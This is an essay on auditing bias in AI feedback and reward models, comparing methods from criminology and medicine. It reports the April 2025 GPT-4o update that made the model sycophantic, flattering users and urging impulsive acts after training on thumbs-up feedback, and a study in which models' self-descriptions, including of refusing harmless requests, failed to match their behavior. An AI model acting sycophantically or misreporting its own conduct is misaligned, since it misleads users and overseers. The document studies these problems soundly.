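By this rule, the North Carolina totals indicate discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, while the result for Asian drivers is inconclusive. For Black drivers, 57 of the 100 departments meet both conditions. The rule can still fail if risk is much more spread out in one group, as in the second reading of the red and blue example. Gaebler and Goel found that their condition approximately held in data on loans, bail, police searches and bar exams. They also applied the rule to 2.8 million police stops in California, and the results suggested widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

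Some researchers have combined the threshold test with the veil of darkness by fitting it separately to stops in daylight and after dark. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, show that this undermines the darkness comparison, because the model can then fit different rates of carrying contraband to the same people in daylight and after dark. Their version uses one risk curve for both conditions and requires each group's threshold after dark to be no higher than in daylight. In simulations it detected more of the biased precincts, although the ordinary test estimated the thresholds more accurately. The simulated data met both of the new requirements, which favored the new version.

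### An outcome test for a reward model

To run an outcome test on a reward model, an auditor needs a decision that depends on its scores, such as a rule that only replies above a cutoff reach users. The auditor also needs to know how those replies turned out, from a source other than the raters, and which group each user or reply belongs to. Suppose that 90% of the replies that reach one group of users solve their problem, compared with 80% for another group. The reward model may be giving replies to the first group lower scores than equally good replies to the second. But the first group may simply ask easier questions, so that most replies to it score far above the cutoff. The same problem made the outcome test for police searches misleading.

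A reward model outputs a score for every reply, whereas police officers don't record how likely they think a driver is to have contraband. An auditor can therefore compare cases with the same score, while criminologists have to estimate a hidden threshold. Scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, so it makes sense to compare pairs of replies with the same score gap. With a gap of 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply in 73% of pairs. If that reply turns out better in 73% of pairs for one group of users but only 60% for another, the scores are a worse guide for the second group.

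This requires an outcome for both replies, but a user normally sees only one. For code, the auditor can run both programs. For advice, the developer would have to show the lower-scoring reply to some randomly chosen users. Police face a similar limit because they don't learn what was in the cars they did not search.

### Labels that a model finds implausible

When no outcomes are available, an auditor can look for labels that do not fit the rest of the data. The usual method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It flags a label when the model confidently predicts a different one. If the method flags far more labels in one group than in others, that group's labels may contain more errors.

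Parikh, Frank and colleagues tested this in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), using images in which annotators had outlined an object, labelling each pixel as inside or outside. In one experiment they took 30,000 pictures of faces and deliberately shrank the outlines for some of the women. The flagged share stayed around 3% for men, but for women it rose from 3.1% with no shrinking to 9.3% when a quarter of the outlines were wrong and 15.0% when half were. The method also correctly indicated that the faulty outlines were too small.

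The standard check did much worse. It measures how well a model's outlines overlap with the recorded ones and compares the result between groups. When the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so a developer relying on the recorded outlines would have thought the model was becoming fairer. But the gap measured against the correct outlines grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

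But confident learning also worked less well when every woman's outline was shrunken. The difference in flagged labels between women and men narrowed, and the sign that the outlines were too small was less than half as strong as when 50% were shrunken. The model had no correct examples for women, so it learned to predict small outlines for them, and its predictions differed little from the labels.

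The method therefore detects inconsistency rather than error. If raters mark down a dialect half the time, their labels contradict one another, and a model may detect the conflict. This kind of audit is least sensitive when the bias is worst, because raters who mark the dialect down every time create a regular pattern that a reward model can learn as easily as any real sign of quality.

The method can also raise false alarms. In a set of skin-lesion images, it flagged 13.9% of those showing lighter skin and 27.2% of those showing darker skin before Parikh and colleagues added any errors. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder to outline.

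Parikh and colleagues partly closed the true gap by telling the model which group had good labels and having it outline everyone in that group's style. When every woman's outline had been shrunk, the gap fell from 21.0 to 8.9 points. But it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which group's are good. An automatic rule that chose the group whose labels were easier to learn reduced the gap only to 16.1 points, and a group's labels can be easy to learn because its images are simple rather than because the labels are good.

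### How much error would overturn the finding?

A modest amount of label error can change a conclusion. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct a case in which group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier looks fair when judged by the recorded labels, because it finds 50% of the positive cases in both groups, but when judged by the true labels it finds 50% in A and 67% in B.

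The 2020 analysis of risk tools by Fogliato and colleagues gives limits on how far such errors can distort a tool's error rates. Here the adjustable parameter α is the share of a group who reoffended without an arrest. Let n be the share whom police did not re-arrest, and h the share whom police did not re-arrest but whom the tool labeled high-risk. If there are no false arrests, the true false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, must satisfy

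(h − α) / (n − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ h / (n − α).

The lower limit applies if the tool labeled all the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the upper limit if it labeled them all low-risk. Suppose that police did not re-arrest 600 people in a group of 1,000, and that the tool had labeled 150 of those 600 high-risk. The recorded false positive rate is 25%. If 100 of the 600 did in fact reoffend (α = 0.10), the true rate is between 10% (50/500) and 30% (150/500).

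Suppose that a second group has an accurate record and a false positive rate of 35%. The finding that the tool wrongly labels the second group more often holds even in the worst case. To overturn it, α would have to exceed 17%, which would raise the first group's reoffense rate from 40% to over 57%, and the tool would need to have labeled nearly all of the hidden reoffenders low-risk. If the second group's false positive rate were 27%, an α of 4.5% could be enough to overturn the finding, even if the difference between the groups were statistically significant.

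The same method shows that hidden reoffending among white defendants cannot explain both disparities in COMPAS, however much of it there was. This is a firmer result than the earlier observation that most splits of the hidden reoffenders widen the disparities. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool falsely labeled white defendants high-risk less often than Black defendants. Among those who did, it falsely labeled white defendants low-risk more often. Hidden reoffending among white defendants narrows the first gap only if the tool gave at least 77% of the hidden reoffenders low scores, and it narrows the second only if the tool gave at least 52% of them high scores. Both conditions cannot hold, because the two shares would add up to more than 100%. The result still assumes that there were no false arrests and that the record for Black defendants is complete.

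*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these limits by computer, which lets an auditor change the assumptions easily. It also warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously reassuring. An auditor who rules out false arrests to simplify the formula may get a narrow range that excludes the true value.

A similar calculation can test the loss of accuracy in *Rejected Dialects*, which relies on the chosen reply still being the better one after translation. Suppose that translation reversed the true order in a share f of the pairs, and that these reversals were unrelated to the models' own mistakes. A model with accuracy a would then appear to have accuracy

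a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × f = a − f × (2a − 1).

With a = 0.78, an apparent loss of 4 points requires f to be about 7%. If translation had reversed which reply was better in one pair out of 14, the models could be just as accurate in AAL as in WME. The high ratings for preserved meaning make that many reversals seem unlikely, but those ratings came from other texts, and the raters didn't judge which of two replies was better. AAL speakers could settle this by judging a few hundred of the translated pairs.

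## What could serve as a second instrument for AI feedback?

Judgments from AAL speakers would give an auditor a new measurement of which reply is better. AI developers could also use several other sources. A much older audit from health care shows most clearly what a second instrument can reveal.

### Measured illness as a check on cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The target was how much care a patient needed, and the proxy was what the patient's care would cost. The tool predicted cost from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. By industry estimates, tools like it scored about 200 million Americans a year.

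The researchers obtained scores from one academic hospital for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The tool looked fair when judged by the bills, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label.

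The tool was unfair when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. These gaps arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

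Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has both lower bills and fewer diagnoses. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the records may have missed more of their illnesses. That error would shrink the measured gap, which makes the finding more convincing.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalizations), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels using only 1,024 patient records. An audit like this can therefore be small, but it requires data on illness, cost, and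 race for the same patients.

### The candidates

AI developers rarely have a ready-made equivalent of those medical records. The table lists what they could collect instead.

| Instrument | What it observes | Nearest crime counterpart | How it can fail by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rater panel | Other people's judgments of the same replies | Witness interviews | Too few members of small groups |
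| Same raters again | Whether a judgment is stable | Repeated self-report interviews | Filtering may remove some groups more |
| User surveys and complaints | Whether the reply helped the person who asked | Victim surveys and calls to the police | Some groups complain or respond less |
| Raters' or models' statements about themselves | Reasons, habits, fatigue | Self-report surveys | Some people have more to lose by being honest |
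| Later outcomes and checkable facts | What happened next, or whether a claim is true | Urine tests | Outcomes also depend on users' circumstances |
| Expert review | A specialist's judgment of quality | Death certificates | Experts know some communities less well |

Having another language model grade the replies would be cheaper than most of these, but it may make the same errors as the reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that ranked the reply humans had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs. On those pairs, a separate language model tended to prefer the same reply as the reward model.

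### A separate panel

An auditor can recruit a new panel of people to judge the same replies that the original raters judged. A panel drawn from the population the system serves avoids errors caused by a contractor's hiring, instructions or workload, but not errors that most people share, such as overrating long replies. Panel members also judge answers to other people's questions, so they may not know whether an answer helped the person who asked.

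To see how much a panel's makeup affects its ratings, researchers need many people to rate the same material. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But all the personal traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

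A small average difference can hide larger ones on particular topics. Race and ethnicity did not predict ratings overall, but they slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children. An auditor should therefore compare a panel with the original raters separately for each kind of text.

A panel of 100 is also too small for studying minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about five members on it. Together they would give 750 ratings, but one unusually strict person would contribute a fifth of them.

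### Asking the same raters again

An auditor can also check the original raters by giving them some items twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not reflect a settled preference, and that developers should check for one before deciding how to combine people's ratings. They describe four consistency checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the replies, and comparing answers to different items about the same value.

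They tried some of these checks on two public datasets not designed for the purpose. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. One person saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

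The researchers judged that 25 of these 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. They attributed most of the others to confusion or inattention. These judgments depend on their reading of each case. A score may also depend on which other replies the rater has just seen, so a changed score does not necessarily mean that the rater had no preference.

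Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of similar prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

Repeating items is cheap. In one of the paper's examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough estimate of each rater's consistency. If a rater agrees with their earlier answer 80% of the time, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 18 percentage points. Repeats are therefore better for comparing groups of raters than for judging individuals.

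Like repeated interviews, these checks miss any error that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be perfectly consistent while measuring different things.

### Whom does a consistency filter remove?

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

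inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores.

They split the raters at the median of this ratio. Then they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

The counts in the paper's appendix are lower than the headline figure suggests. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine them.

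A larger problem is that the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so a single theme is likely to contain prompts of very different severity. A rater who notices these differences gives varied scores and gets a high ratio, while one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm gets a low ratio. This could explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, but the filter may instead be removing people who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

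A filter that favors strict raters could also change which groups are represented, since strictness varied with education, gender and politics. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal traits predicted the ratio among 97 raters and found only small effects. They conclude that inconsistency is not confined to particular demographic groups.

Their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. With other traits held equal, the estimated ratio was 0.06 higher for Black raters than for white raters. The standard deviation between raters was only about 0.09, so if the difference were real and the ratios followed a bell curve, a cutoff that removed half of the white raters would remove about three-quarters of the Black raters. But the standard errors on the two estimates, 0.039 and 0.030, are large enough that there may be no difference. The study therefore does not show that the filter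 is unfair, but it cannot rule out a large disparity.

In the Seattle delinquency study, test-retest reliability was lowest for Black males with a police record, so dropping unreliable respondents would have removed them most often. Anyone who filters raters should report how many people the filter removes from each group and check whether the results change after restoring each group's original weight.

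### Fatigue and distress

Raters may also judge consistently for an hour and then change as they tire. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related problem. They suspect, though they have no data of their own yet, that people who spend long periods on distressing material begin to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over replies that move on to advice. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, with little from people who compare chatbot replies.

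Their arithmetic shows why the idea is worth testing. If raters make 20% of their choices in such a state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, the recorded preference shifts by 3 points regardless of the dataset's size.

Companies seldom record how raters are feeling, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes: the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of the session, and the gaps between judgments. Their planned pilot would use 200 prompts to compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training, and check whether software can reliably measure features of the replies such as early emotional validation. It would not test whether distressed raters caused those features, because that requires records that only developers and their contractors hold.

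A developer could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning raters to distressing or ordinary material and showing everyone the same pairs of replies before and after. Without random assignment, one contractor or region might handle most of the distressing work, and a difference caused by the work could look like a difference between groups of people.

### The people who asked

Users know things that raters have to guess, such as what they needed and whether the answer worked. Developers already collect some of this information through complaints and thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Like calls to the police, these record only the cases someone chose to report.

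A survey of randomly selected users is closer to a victimization survey. It includes people who had a bad experience and said nothing, and researchers can ask whether respondents pressed the thumbs-down button. The answers give a reporting rate for each group. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 bad replies to each of two groups, and receives 100 thumbs-down from group A and 40 from group B. If the survey finds that people in A report 10% of bad replies and people in B report 4%, dividing the thumbs-down counts by these rates gives 1,000 bad replies in each group, whereas the raw counts make group B's service look much better.

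Surveying users works only for problems they notice. Many people cannot tell when a confident answer about tax law is wrong. Users may also like a reply that harms them later or harms someone else. A survey of current users leaves out people who gave up on the system because it served them badly. If one group leaves more often, its remaining members will look unusually satisfied.

### Raters and models describing themselves

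Developers can also ask raters why they chose a reply, or whether they were tired. As with surveys about delinquency, the answers depend on what people risk by being honest. A rater who fears losing work has a reason to hide fatigue, so raters may hide it more often in countries where insecure contracts are more common.

Asking a language model about its own behavior is easier, but we have little reason to trust the answers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate 300 of those replies.

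The models' self-descriptions were very stable but barely matched human ratings. Across five traits, the average correlation between the two was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were very noisy, but a perfectly accurate questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

The mismatch between models' self-descriptions and human ratings was clear for guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses ambiguous requests. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average.

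Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval included zero, and models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer replies.

The study covered only 25 models, some from the same developer, so it could have missed moderate correlations for single traits. The models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same behavior, so a different questionnaire might do better. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behavior match.

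On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed more closely with AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). This comes from a single test that barely reached significance, but it is a reason not to use one model-generated measure to confirm another.

### Outcomes and checkable facts

An auditor can run a program's tests, look up a quotation or check a date. These checks are the closest thing in AI to a urine test, because their results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the reply.

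But checkable facts cover only some questions. If one group of users mostly asks for code and another for advice about family conflicts, an audit based on checkable facts will cover the first group well and the second hardly at all. The checks also need to suit the users, since a reply about tenants' rights may be correct in one state and wrong in another.

To evaluate advice, the developer would need to find out what happened afterward, but outcomes depend on more than the reply. Two people may get equally good help with appealing an insurance decision, but the one who can afford a lawyer is more likely to win. Comparing only their outcomes would wrongly suggest that the other person got worse advice. Timing also matters, because a survey the next day may record relief at advice that turns out badly six months later.

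An outcome can be objective and still be a poor instrument. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias they found to health-care cost, a later outcome that the hospital measured accurately. Next-day return visits to a chatbot are just as easy to count, but people may return because the chatbot solved their problem or because they still need help with it.

### Expert review

A doctor can notice that a reassuring answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, an omission an ordinary rater would probably miss. The nearest equivalent in crime statistics is a medical examiner's or coroner's finding of homicide on a death certificate. But experts are expensive, and their knowledge can be uneven. For example, a specialist who rarely treats patients from a community may misjudge advice written for it.

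Experts' judgments can also follow the proxy too closely to be an independent check on it. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enroll them in the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score ranges would have given 26.9%.

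Doctors' review therefore removed little of the bias. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so this result doesn't reflect the doctors' judgment alone. But the score had already determined which patients the doctors considered. Experts who audit a reward model should judge replies without seeing the scores, and their sample should include low-scoring replies.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

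OpenAI overruled an expert warning when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

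Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's everyday behavior. Its evaluations on standard sets of prompts generally looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared results, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model said its behavior felt "slightly off". They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no pre-release test for it.

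OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update. Within two days, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, April 28. It later called the release "the wrong call".

The favorable evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not it has become more helpful. The standard evaluations had different sources of error, but they did not measure sycophancy, so good results were not evidence against it. Only the testers compared the model's general behavior with OpenAI's written principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

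The A/B tests could also have hidden differences between users, because OpenAI judged them by aggregate results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission in that statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An average over a short test can look good even if the model is harming a small group of users who rely on it for emotional support.

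Still, the decision was harder than it seems in hindsight. The testers' objection was vague, and a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would rarely release anything. OpenAI now says it will block releases over behavior problems on the basis of such judgments, even when A/B tests look good. To decide how much weight to give the testers, it would need a record of their past warnings and of what happened after each release, including those they approved. It could then estimate the testers' sensitivity and specificity, and check whether they notice problems equally well for different groups of users.

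## How can auditors tell whether instruments share the same errors?

OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update relied on the same kind of user feedback as its training. Other overlaps between instruments are harder to spot. Instruments that tend to be wrong on the same cases have *correlated errors*, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

To tell whether two instruments share the same errors, an auditor has to know which of the answers they agree on are wrong, because the rate of agreement can be the same whether or not their errors are related. Suppose two graders mark replies as acceptable or bad and agree on 82% of them. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of replies and both wrong on 1%. But they would also agree on 82% if each were right only 70% of the time, with both right on 61% and both wrong on 21%.

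### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easy to study with multiple-choice questions whose answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from a public leaderboard called Helm. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

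Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the 60% figure doesn't show that they learned their mistakes from the same data. But the cause matters little to an auditor, who can't use a second grader to catch the first grader's mistake if both accept the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate grader may therefore be less independent of other accurate models than the grader it replaces.

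Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect grading. They used the most accurate model from each company as a *judge*, a language model that grades other models' output, and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

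### How many votes is a panel worth?

Developers often try to cancel out such errors by taking a majority vote among judges from several companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

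To measure error correlation, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item a judge got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, and then correlated these lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

For the two graders who agree on 82% of replies, φ is 0 if each is right 90% of the time and 0.57 if each is right 70% of the time. Kohli's judges had an average of 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this average into a number of effective votes, which is how many judges with unrelated errors would carry as much information as the panel of k judges:

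effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, five judges are worth about 1.95 votes, and no number of judges can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of judges with the same individual error patterns but no shared errors, the majority was right on about 94%. The nine real judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been unrelated.

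Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest similarity, at 0.60. A panel of seven, with the best judge from each developer, was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. On pairs of replies from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel was less accurate than its best member (92.7% against 95.5%).

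These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the errors of newer ones may be more or less correlated, so an auditor should measure the correlation for the judges in use. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 labeled items.

### Mistakes in the reference labels

All these measurements rely on reference labels, which may be wrong. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make an error. Suppose that two judges each err on 10% of yes-or-no items, that the reference labels are wrong on 10%, and that all these errors are independent. Measured against the labels, the judges' errors would have a correlation of 0.39, about the same as Kohli's average, although the true correlation is zero.

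Kim and colleagues compared 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

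Wrong labels probably explain only part of Kohli's result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also checked whether the judges struggled with the same difficult items, by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the original correlation. Some items may still be hard for language models but not for people.

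People seem to make more independent errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favors people because their most common answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have counted as an error.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

An audit of group-dependent error needs more than a count of effective votes. Suppose that nine judges each wrongly reject 10% of good replies to group A and 30% of good replies to group B, and that their errors are unrelated within each group. If the good replies are split evenly between the groups, the correlation between any two judges' errors is only 0.06, and the panel is worth six independent votes. Yet all nine judges share a bias that makes replies to group B look worse than they are. A majority vote would shrink the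 false difference between the groups but not remove it, since it would still reject about 10% of good replies to group B and 0.1% of good replies to group A.

The auditor therefore has to compare error rates within each group, separately for good and bad replies. That requires reference labels for both groups.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Statisticians can use *latent class models* to estimate the accuracy of several instruments when nobody knows the truth. These models treat the true status of each case as hidden and estimate the true rate and the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for errors in medical records and tried it on five anesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery.

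A simple calculation shows how this can work. If two instruments have unrelated errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the truth, as in the Seattle comparison of surveys with police records. Two instruments give one equation with two unknowns, but three instruments give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose that instruments 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.60, 1 and 3 have 0.48, and 2 and 3 have 0.45. Then

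(correlation of 1 with truth)² = 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.45 = 0.64,

so instrument 1 has a correlation of 0.80 with the truth. The same calculation gives 0.75 for instrument 2 and 0.60 for instrument 3.

A latent class model for yes-or-no judgments estimates each instrument's sensitivity and specificity, along with the true rate. With three instruments, that makes seven unknowns. The instruments' answers can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven free numbers, or free cells.

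| Instruments | Unknowns in one group | Free cells in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Software usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each case as correct. It calculates each instrument's error rates against those verdicts, then uses the rates to update the probability that each case is truly positive, giving more weight to more accurate instruments. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

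Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Nobody knew which men had the condition, but the model estimated that 5.4% did and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

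The second radiologist looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may instead have made similar mistakes. In the example with three correlations above, if instruments 1 and 2 shared some errors, their correlation might be 0.75 instead of 0.60. The formula would then overstate the accuracy of those two and understate that of instrument 3, which is independent, giving correlations with the truth of 0.89 for instrument 1, 0.84 for instrument 2 and 0.54 for instrument 3.

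Shared errors are a serious danger for an audit that combines two language models with a human panel. If the language models share a bias, a latent class model will tend to attribute their disagreement with the panel to errors by the panel.

Data from three instruments cannot test whether their errors are unrelated, because the model's seven unknowns use up all seven free cells. With four instruments, six cells are left over, so an analyst can check how well the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss correlated errors, and that a poor fit can have other causes. Choosing instruments that work in different ways is safer. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that errors are often related when medical tests measure the same biomarker, or when every test is more likely to detect severe cases.

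When Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method to the nine judges, it was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, its best result closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and a panel with unrelated errors. The method can still be better than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that this alternative is much worse than wrongly assuming unrelated errors, although that assumption also biases the estimates.

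### Two instruments in two groups

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two instruments can be enough if an analyst uses both in two groups with different true rates. Each group supplies three free cells, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns, which are a sensitivity and a specificity for each instrument and a true rate for each group.

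Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates.

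The count of six unknowns assumes that each instrument is equally accurate in both groups. That may be reasonable for a skin test, but Walter and Irwig note that a breast cancer scan may have different error rates at different ages because breast tissue changes. An audit of group-dependent error cannot assume equal accuracy, because that is what it tests. Without the assumption, there are ten unknowns and still only six free cells.

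If the assumption is false, the method can give a wrong answer that fits the data. Suppose 30% of replies are bad in each group, and two instruments each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in group A, but 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity in group B. The table compares the true values for group B with those the method would infer.

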